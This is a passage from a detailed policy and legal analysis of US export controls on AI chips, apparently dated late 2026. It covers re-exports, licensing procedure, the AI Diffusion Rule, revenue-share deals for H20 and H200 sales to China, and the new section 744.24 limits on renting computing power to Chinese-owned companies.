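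Two years later the operator sells some of the servers to a company in the United Arab Emirates. This is a re-export under US law, and the German operator is responsible for any licence. BIS set the current terms in July 2026 with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The UAE gained easier access to many American goods, but BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for UAE government agencies and approved companies. Government-owned corporations do not count as agencies. If the buyer and every end user are approved, the operator needs no US licence. Otherwise it must apply to BIS for one.

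The approved buyers include certain US-headquartered AI companies and two AI companies based in the UAE. Those two must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. Supplying a buyer elsewhere in the Gulf, for example in Saudi Arabia or Qatar, would still require a licence, because both countries are in a group for which BIS requires one.

The server is also leaving the EU, so if the EU list covers it, the operator needs a separate authorisation from BAFA, the German export control office. The operator would then need both permits, and either BAFA or BIS could refuse the sale even if the other approved it.

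The operator sells the remaining servers, which have Taiwanese-made processors, from Frankfurt to a Dublin company owned by a Chinese technology group. EU law does not treat this as an export, so the operator needs no permission from BAFA. It does need a US licence from BIS, because the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. It would also need a BIS licence to sell the servers to a Chinese-owned company in Frankfurt, because US law would treat that sale as an in-country transfer.

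The headquarters test does not apply if the Dublin company wants an ordinary office server, made in Texas, with no AI chips in it. If the Chinese parent is on the Entity List but the Irish subsidiary is not, the operator can generally sell the server without a licence today, as long as it is not meant for the parent. If the affiliates rule returns in January, the same sale would need a licence.

### Those whom the rules barely reach

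The EAR does not cover a manufacturer that uses no American parts, technology, software or tools, and employs no Americans. No such company makes leading AI chips at scale today. The chips that SMIC makes for Huawei are probably subject to the EAR, and BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend processors had likely been made in breach of US rules. BIS can cut off SMIC's access to spare parts, upgrades and new machines, but it cannot stop SMIC from running machines it already owns. As Chinese toolmakers improve, SMIC's chips could also cease to be subject to the EAR.

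The rules are also hard to enforce on chips already in China. A company that lawfully bought Nvidia's A800s before October 2023 can keep using them. Reselling them to another Chinese company may require a US licence, but BIS can enforce that only if it learns of the sale. Its officials can carry out checks abroad, and the EAR commit them to act consistently with the host country's laws "to the extent possible". In practice, they can't inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's permission.

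The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a broker in Shenzhen whom US prosecutors charge with smuggling chips can avoid trial by staying in China. BIS can bar the broker from dealing in American goods, but that may have little effect on someone who already uses front companies.

### Why foreign companies comply

An established company has much more to lose. TSMC cannot run its leading factories without equipment and software from the United States, and the German operator needs Nvidia to sell it the next generation of chips. BIS can cut off either supply by listing the company or issuing a denial order, which bars the company from transactions involving items subject to the EAR.

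In April 2018 BIS banned American suppliers from dealing with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership.

BIS can also fine violators up to twice the value of a transaction, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. Companies also pass the rules on to one another. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states that a product would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain buyers or countries. A distributor in Munich that receives one can hardly claim later that it didn't know this. The legal definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so deliberate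 ignorance is not a defence.

The November 2026 rule also puts pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says countries that tolerate evasion could face US import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. Foreign persons involved could be added to the Entity List or temporarily lose access to US exports.

### The objection to extraterritorial law

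International law normally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do. A sale of Taiwanese servers between a German company and an Irish one involves neither American territory nor American nationals. Critics argue that the United States has in effect given goods a nationality and used it to govern foreigners. In *Export Controls on Advanced Technology*, Shi and He (2025), two legal scholars at Peking University, treat the reach of the US rules as a legal challenge for China and look for remedies in both American and Chinese law.

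European governments have also made this objection. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to block a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe by extending US controls to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. The administration withdrew the measures within months. European governments have not resisted the chip controls in this way. The EU's blocking statute, which forbids companies to comply with certain US measures, covers laws on Cuba and Iran and would not protect the German operator.

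The United States replies that its jurisdiction follows the goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS may regulate re-exports and in-country transfers of items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction". On this view, foreign companies that dislike the conditions attached to American technology can buy something else. BIS also argues that controls beyond the US border are necessary. In its January 2025 rule, it described persistent attempts to obtain chips through intermediaries and shell companies, and cited reports of Chinese firms buying through foreign subsidiaries. Controls that stopped at the US border would not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to buyers elsewhere.

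The necessity argument is convincing about what works, but it does not establish that the United States has a right to do it. The argument about conditions is strongest for a machine that Lam Research sold to SK Hynix, because the buyer knew the terms. It is much weaker for the German operator, which bought from a Taiwanese company and whose connection to the United States may be a testing machine in another company's factory.

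The United States has relaxed its rules for allies that adopt similar controls. Any US content normally brings certain lithography machines under US controls, but this rule does not apply if the country of first export has the same equipment on its own control list. Japan has listed it since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024. The Japanese and Dutch governments therefore decide whether their own companies' machines can be exported. This answers the objection in their case, but only because they agreed to the controls Washington wanted.

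In October 2025 China copied the US method, announcing that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. It suspended the measure a month later as part of the same deal that halted the affiliates rule. Both governments would now find it hard to object in principle to the other's controls on foreign-made goods.

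## How licences are decided

An exporter whose sale needs a US licence applies to BIS. Three other departments also review the application, and a dispute among the agencies can go up to the President. The outcome depends heavily on the presumption officials must start with, which for some buyers is close to a refusal.

### From filing to decision

Suppose the German data-centre operator wants to sell fifty H100 servers to a university in Saudi Arabia. Because the servers are already abroad, it can apply for the licence itself through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system. If they were leaving the United States, only someone in the United States could apply, so the manufacturer or an American distributor would have to do it.

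The applicant has to give the classification, quantity and value of the goods, explain what the buyer will use them for, and name every party to the transaction, including middlemen. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that the basic form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. An application for AI chips probably takes longer, because the applicant may have to attach supporting evidence.

An executive order from 1995 sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and they have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If all of them agree with BIS, the matter ends there. If not, the dispute moves up a ladder:

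1. The Operating Committee brings together officials from the four departments. Its chair, a Commerce Department appointee, hears the others and then decides alone.
2. A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote and the majority wins.
3. The next appeal goes to a board of cabinet members, which the Commerce Secretary chairs.
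4. The President has the last word.

The order allows 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, but this excludes time BIS spends waiting for more information or checking the buyer, so cases can take much longer. The appeals process favours the Commerce Department, because its appointee decides first and any agency that disagrees must keep appealing. An appeal also achieves little when the President has already announced the policy, as President Trump did with the H200.

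Before refusing a licence, BIS explains its reasons and gives the applicant 20 days to respond. A refused applicant can appeal within BIS but will get little help from the courts, because Congress exempted these decisions from the law under which judges normally review federal agencies' actions. If BIS approves the sale, the licence covers only the named goods, quantities and parties, and usually lasts four years.

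### What the standards mean in practice

Many companies that face a presumption of denial don't apply for a licence. When BIS moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review, it predicted 100 more applications a year because companies that had held back would now apply. Refusal statistics therefore understate how much trade the presumption stops.

In case-by-case review, officials weigh the buyer, the use and the quantity without presuming approval or denial. They can refuse a sale even if it meets every published condition. Applications for some destinations carry a presumption of approval, so officials need a reason to refuse them.

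A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence. The exporter checks for itself whether the sale meets the conditions, keeps records, and is liable if it gets this wrong. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets companies send AI chips to private firms in most countries for development, production or storage. A chip designer can use it to have processors packaged in Malaysia, but the packager can't then use them in a data centre.

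### How the United States sorts countries

BIS puts countries into lettered groups, and one country can be in several. Group A contains partners, with the closest in A:5. Group B is a broad group of countries that can receive some goods under licence exceptions. Group D lists countries of concern, with columns for national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). Group E covers state sponsors of terrorism and countries under a US embargo.

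The important columns for AI chips are D:1, D:4 and D:5. Mongolia is in D:1, Saudi Arabia is in D:4, and China is in all three. The columns were not drawn up with AI in mind. Exports of these chips to Saudi Arabia, for example, need a licence because of old concerns about missiles, which have little to do with whether a university in Riyadh would pass its servers to China.

Twenty-five of the 27 EU member states are in Country Group A:5. The other two, Cyprus and Malta, are in A:6, a second group of partners. Cyprus was also listed as an arms-embargoed country when BIS wrote its 2023 chip rule, but the rule made an exception for it. AI chips can therefore generally go to any EU country without a US licence.

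### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to replace this patchwork with a single worldwide system. BIS reasoned that developers need large clusters of chips to train the most advanced models, so a government that controls where the clusters go can influence who builds those models. It also argued that every export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even one to a trusted buyer in an allied country. Its rule therefore required a licence to export AI chips to any destination, with exceptions that divided the world into three tiers.

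The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, which could buy almost freely. It included ten EU members, among them Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, where the presumption of denial still applied. All other countries were in the middle tier and would have faced limits that did not apply to the top tier. They included India, Israel, Singapore and the other 17 EU members, such as Poland and Portugal.

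Those limits capped the combined TPP of the chips each middle-tier country could receive through 2027 at 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the cap. Data-centre operators could exceed it if they met security standards and won approval from BIS. A big American cloud company with this status could place up to 25% of its AI computing power outside top-tier countries, but no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

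The rule also created the first US control on model weights, under entry 4E091. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS considered weights worth protecting because a model's design is often public or easy to work out, but producing the weights requires an expensive training run. Chip controls alone would have left a gap, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it.

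Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster point to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS said that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Poland was one of these countries, although it had done nothing to suggest that it would pass chips to China.

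BIS made this change with a press release, so the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was a rule. According to Pillsbury, companies had to make their own judgements about risk in the meantime.

In November 2026 BIS finally removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the entry for model weights, but kept the exception for Advanced Compute Manufacturing. This ended the United States' attempt to ration AI chips by country, but its foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide.

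### The position since 19 November 2026

The new rule restored the licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced. In 2023, when BIS first extended these requirements beyond the arms-embargoed countries (D:5), it set a presumption of approval for most buyers in D:1 and D:4.

It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. None is under a US arms embargo, and Singapore is even in Country Group A:6 with Cyprus and Malta. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

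In the five countries, buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a German cloud company there has to apply for one. The US government may reasonably place more trust in companies it can prosecute at home, but the exemption doesn't cover companies from Germany, the Netherlands or Japan, even though their governments run their own export controls.

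| Sale of AI chips above the 3A090 limits | US licence | How officials review it |
|---|---|---|
| To an EU member state | No | – |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer has US headquarters or a US parent | Individual application |
| To D:1 or D:4 countries, such as Mongolia or Saudi Arabia | Yes | Individual application |
| From the United States to China or Macau, H200-class or below | Yes | Case by case, if the applicant meets the conditions |
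| Any other sale to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| To a Chinese-owned company in any other country | Yes | Presumption of denial |

The table leaves out exceptions for particular buyers, such as those in the United Arab Emirates, and the separate licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an "interim final rule", so it took effect at once and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. In its press release, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although neither normally reviews licences.

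### The H20 and the revenue share

By July 2025 the US government had reversed its three-month-old ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In August it became public that, in return, Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

Nvidia told investors that US officials expected to receive 15% or more of the revenue from H20 sales, but that the government had not published a rule requiring it. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip and questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors, which Nvidia denied building. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15% share would be about $7.5 million.

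### The terms for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. This time BIS wrote a rule, the January 2026 policy, which caps TPP at 21,000 and memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200 is well under both ceilings, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is only just under them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so officials probably set the ceilings with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

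BIS caps a chip's shipments to China at 50% of its US shipments, measured in total TPP from the day the chip first shipped to American customers until the day of the application. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. Because the count starts at the chip's launch, an older chip keeps a large allowance even after Americans stop buying it. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no allowance.

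Besides promising not to delay American orders, the applicant must show that the sale will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. This is hard to verify because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so almost any wafer used for one could arguably have been used for the other. The licensing decision therefore depends heavily on how strictly BIS interprets "diverted".

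Before export, a laboratory checks the two chip specifications that have upper limits, along with memory capacity and link speed. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the work there and have no financial interest in the sale. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

Other conditions concern the buyer. The applicant has to confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the physical security at the site, and list any customers in China or seven other places who will use the chips remotely.

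The rule covers only exports from the United States, even though the chips come from Taiwan. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* suggests that this is because the government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States, and the easier licensing terms appear to depend on that tariff being paid. An H200 for Tencent therefore goes from Taiwan to the United States, where it is taxed and tested before being shipped to China.

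### Whether the payments are legal

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court has enforced this strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because the charge depended on the cargo's value and not on the services the exporter used. The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits fees for processing or considering a licence application. A 15% government share of revenue from licensed exports looks open to legal challenge on both grounds, and Democratic senators questioned its legality in August 2025. The government could argue that the companies agreed to pay, but they had little choice if they couldn't get a licence otherwise.

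The H200 tariff is easier to defend because the government charges it on imports. However, according to Baker McKenzie, it does not apply to chips imported to support the American technology supply chain. If the tariff falls mostly on chips that are then re-exported, a court might treat it as an export tax. Someone harmed by the payment would first have to sue. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious candidates, but both need the goodwill of the government that issues their licences.

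### Approved, delivered and accepted

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish figures for China. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

Companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which account for 31% of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

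Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. The department replied that its January rule imposes significant security requirements on applicants. Both statements can be true, because the Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a company from receiving a licence, and BIS applies its own definition of a military end user. It is still hard to see what assurance the certification about military use provides if the Pentagon and the Commerce Department can reach opposite conclusions about Tencent.

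Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, adds that Kessler's count included Hong Kong. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US had cleared about ten companies by May. If each had received 10,000 chips, the total would be 11% of the number approved.

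James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China decides its own import licences for the H200 case by case. Most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the chips are confined to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by November.

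### Whether to sell older chips to China

One argument for the sales is that they raise money. If an H200 is worth $30,000, a 25% tariff on all 879,000 approved chips would raise about $6.6 billion. Nvidia would keep much more and could spend some of it on research. So far the sums have been small because few chips have been delivered.

The more serious argument for allowing sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Every Nvidia chip sold in China delays that move and takes a sale from Huawei. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick openly described the aim as getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. On this view, a ban would give Huawei a protected market in which to improve.

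Beijing's behaviour weakens this argument. The Chinese government can see the dependence too, and its import licences let companies have enough H200s to relieve a shortage while leaving most of the market to domestic suppliers. The companies clearly want the chips, as applications for 3.4 million suggest, but their government controls how many get in, so selling more is unlikely to create dependence.

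Opponents worry most about computing power. Measured in TPP, the 879,000 approved chips have at least as much as 386,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Their total is also more than 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country such as Poland without special approval. If Beijing relaxed its limits, licences that BIS has already granted could quickly add much more capacity. That risk seems larger than the benefit of keeping some Chinese programmers on CUDA.

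Even if the payments are legal, they undermine the purpose of a licence, which is supposed to record a judgement that a sale is safe enough. Once the government takes a percentage, officials also have a financial reason to approve sales, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or money decided the matter. The arrangement is also awkward for allies. Washington has pressed the Dutch government to block ASML's sales to China on security grounds, and ASML isn't compensated for the sales it loses.

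## How the rules treat rented computing power

In 2025 Tencent could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it was using thousands of them in a data centre outside Osaka. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing into AI infrastructure the year before. Datasection's contracts tied to Tencent, made through a third company, were worth more than $1.2 billion and covered much of its first batch of 15,000 Blackwell processors. *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (MEXC, 2025), a press report, describes the arrangement as legal.

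Renting gives a developer most of what it would get from owning the chips. The developer sends its program and data over the internet, the chips train the model, and the developer downloads the weights. A 70-gigabyte model takes about ten minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. Until November 2026, US export controls put few restrictions on this kind of rental.

### Why renting was not an export

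The US rules apply to goods, software and technology, and renting a chip remotely does not move it. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software similarly. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server without causing an export, provided the customer could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

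In May 2025 BIS warned that a cloud provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But the rules did not limit how many chips an ordinary commercial customer such as Tencent could rent.

The November 2026 rule leaves the two opinions in place. BIS still does not require a licence for the rental itself, but it requires one for the chips because the data centre receiving them will rent them to Chinese companies. Wiley Rein consider this a material narrowing of the old position. The rule also leaves a gap, because it applies only when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If a data centre in Virginia buys its chips in the United States and rents them to a company in Beijing, none of these seems to happen.

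### What section 744.24 requires

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, covers shipments and transfers of AI chips anywhere in the world. A company needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies whether those customers get access directly or through a middleman, so Datasection's use of a third company would not avoid it.

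The control covers chips in entry 3A090, servers in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately or chips below the 3A090 limits, such as the H20.

What counts is the seller's knowledge at the time of the transaction, and being aware that something is highly probable qualifies as knowing it. A server manufacturer that sells 2,000 Blackwell chips to a small Japanese company with one large customer therefore has to ask who that customer is.

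A change in how chips are used after their sale can require a licence. For example, a data centre that buys chips to serve German carmakers may need one if it rents them to Alibaba two years later. Without this rule, a provider could avoid the requirement by buying chips before finding Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

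BIS also removed the usual allowance for small amounts of US content. Suppose a European company builds a data centre in a shipping container, and American chips make up 20% of its value. Under the ordinary 25% rule, the container would be outside the EAR for most destinations. But under section 744.24, the chips inside remain subject to US control if someone in the supply chain knows the container will serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

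Officials review applications case by case. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. The review policy is less strict than his statement suggests. Officials would start with a presumption of refusal if Tencent's own subsidiary in Japan applied to buy 1,000 Blackwell chips, but would have no presumption either way if a Japanese company applied to buy the same chips and rent them to Tencent.

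Treating rentals differently from sales makes some sense, because the Japanese owner keeps the hardware and can cut the customer off, which nobody can do once Tencent has the servers. But renting is safer only if the owner monitors how the customer uses the chips and is willing to lose the business.

### The threshold in chips

The licence requirement starts when Chinese customers have access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

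12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide at most 757 H100s without a licence. For the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, the limit is 333 chips, enough for 41 full servers of eight. Nvidia's later B300 is much faster on 4-bit numbers and has a TPP of about 60,000, which lowers the limit to about 200 chips.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it uses them. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a single day exceeds the limit with 24,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 757 all year stays within it despite getting 6.6 million.

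A cluster of 757 H100s, just under the threshold, could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, which it released in December 2024, and the H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100. Training a much larger model would take far longer. The control on model weights that BIS has now withdrawn began at 10^26 operations, and 757 H100s running at 40% of their full speed on 16-bit numbers would need more than ten years to perform that many.

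Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, 757 H100s have the arithmetic speed to process at most about 10.7 million tokens a second. A real service would fall well short of this, but even a fifth of that rate would give about 70,000 people 30 tokens a second each at the same time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is targeting computing power that can train or run advanced models capable of supporting military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. The threshold is better suited to restricting training than to restricting the running of models. It keeps a Chinese developer from training a leading model at one rented site, but an intelligence agency would need far fewer than 757 chips to run a model for a few hundred analysts.

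The rental limit also looks strict compared with the sales that the same department has approved. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, and BIS approved the sale of 150,000 H200s to Tencent. That is about 198 times the number that a data centre in Osaka could rent to Tencent without a licence.

### Linked data centres

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's chips over several linked sites. Suppose a provider gives a Chinese customer 300 H100s in each of Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP. If the sites are linked, BIS counts the combined 14.2 million, and the provider needs a licence.

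Large cloud companies routinely move work between sites and keep copies of data in several places, so many of them could meet this definition without building anything for a Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they offer to Chinese-owned companies from the rest. It also suggests they consider submitting comments on the threshold and the method of adding sites together by 19 January 2027.

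The rules are less clear on whether a provider must add up the computing power it supplies to different customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in its summary to supplying "companies" from the listed countries, but describes the licence requirement in terms of access for "an entity". Under the second wording, two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each might both be below the limit. A cautious provider would count them together, since the threshold is an aggregate and the consequences of guessing wrong are serious.

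### The exception for recommender systems

BIS does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video a social network plays next. It reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters a great deal to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, which uses AI chips outside China to select videos for its users. Without it, BIS would have had to decide whether data centres across Europe and Asia could keep serving an app with over a billion users.

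The same chips can be used to recommend videos and to train a language model on the same day. A data-centre owner can measure electricity use and network traffic but usually can't see a customer's code, which customers have good commercial reasons to keep private. These measurements may not show which kind of system is running, because recommender systems have become more like language models and some now use the same basic design. The owner has to rely on contract terms, audits and the customer's word. If the customer switches to another use above the threshold, the exception no longer applies.

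### Existing services and shipments

Some data centres were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Applying by then is not enough. A licence decision can take more than 90 days, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline.

The stated consequence is also unusual. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to withhold the next generation of chips than a penalty for the current service. That reading would fit the 2009 opinion, since renting out chips already in place may involve no new export. The threat would still worry data centre operators that plan to replace their hardware.

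A separate 30-day period, ending on 19 December 2026, applies to shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect, but only if they meet certain conditions.

### Whether the earlier deals were legal

In the rule, BIS also made assertions about the legal status of AI data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster call these assertions "significant but contestable". A great deal of money depends on that status, because an operator that needed a licence and lacked one may have broken the law.

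The older headquarters test could be read to cover the chips in Osaka, because it applies to chips that are "for" a Chinese-owned company. Tencent did not own the chips or take delivery of them, but if Datasection bought them to fill a contract for Tencent, they could be called "for" Tencent in ordinary English.

Operators have a strong reply, because BIS had told the industry twice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it never withdrew the advice. In its own rule, BIS also describes section 744.24 as a "new control" and a "logical extension of existing controls", which would be odd if the existing controls already covered the same deals. The case against an operator looks strongest where the Chinese customer chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and took the whole site, and weak where a cloud company bought chips for general use and later rented some of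 them to a Chinese firm.

The May 2026 guidance let operators keep running chips they had received without a necessary licence, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains, but it did not excuse the original purchase. It also pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) treats as a possible sign of closer enforcement. An operator now has to decide whether to report a deal it believes was lawful, since reporting could reduce a penalty but would also draw attention to the deal.

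### A European provider with a Chinese customer

If the German data-centre operator rents 500 of its 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a software company in Dublin, it now has to find out who ultimately owns that company, whether or not EU law also requires it to.

The operator can start with the Dublin company's annual accounts, which normally name the parent whose group accounts include it. The operator can then check the Legal Entity Identifier database, a free international register in which many companies report their direct and ultimate parents. Neither source is complete, so the operator should also ask the customer for an ownership chart and a signed statement, and require the customer to report any change.

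A company's place of incorporation can be misleading. Tencent and Alibaba are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but have their headquarters in Shenzhen and Hangzhou. A start-up that Chinese founders have moved to Singapore is harder to classify, particularly if most of its managers and engineers are still in Beijing. US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese customers get round the controls.

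BIS also expects data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, which is broader than checking for a parent company. A 20% Chinese shareholder would not normally make the Dublin company Chinese under the licence requirement, but the operator should ask whether that shareholder has special voting rights or appoints the management.

If the ultimate parent turns out to be in China, the operator next adds up the computing power it rents to Chinese-owned customers. The 500 chips amount to 7.9 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence for this customer alone. If a second Chinese-owned customer rents 300 chips, the total rises over the threshold to 12.7 million. The operator could then cap the two customers at a combined 757 chips, establish that one runs only a recommender system, or apply to BIS. It would have to repeat these steps for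 any linked sites.

Operators need to take particular care with resellers. An operator that rents 1,000 chips to a French company, which then rents them to others, must know who the final users are. The contract can require the reseller to name its customers, forbid further subletting, and give the operator the right to suspend access.

The operator's suppliers will ask the same questions before they deliver more servers, because they also need a licence if they know the chips will serve Chinese customers above the threshold. An operator that hides such a customer therefore risks losing its supply of servers as well as being penalised.

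### The burden on providers and the splitting of workloads

Cloud companies object to having to investigate their customers. A customer can often open an account with an email address and a credit card, and providers can learn little about a corporate group from a bank account. But the burden is smaller than it first appears, because renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and providers usually know something about customers who spend that much. Adding up many small accounts that may belong to the same group is harder.

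Many operators also already make such checks. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the Trump administration was already imposing, deal by deal, many of the customer checks that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required. The terms for selling H200s to China, for example, include customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Section 744.24 extends similar duties to data centres that never negotiated a deal with the US government.

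A more serious weakness is that a developer can split its rentals among providers. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and have 7,500 chips, with no provider above the threshold. If the developer connected the ten sites itself, they might count as linked, but the providers would not necessarily know about one another.

How much a developer gains from splitting computing across sites depends on the work. Connections between cities are far slower than those inside a data centre, which hinders training one model across several sites. Methods that let distant sites work separately and exchange results less often reduce the problem but are somewhat less efficient. Running a finished model across several sites loses almost no efficiency, since a few chips can answer each request without contacting the other sites. Models can also generate trial answers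 this way during later stages of training. A register of large rentals would help to detect such splitting, but it would require providers to share commercially sensitive information about their customers with a foreign government.

### Whether China should be allowed to rent

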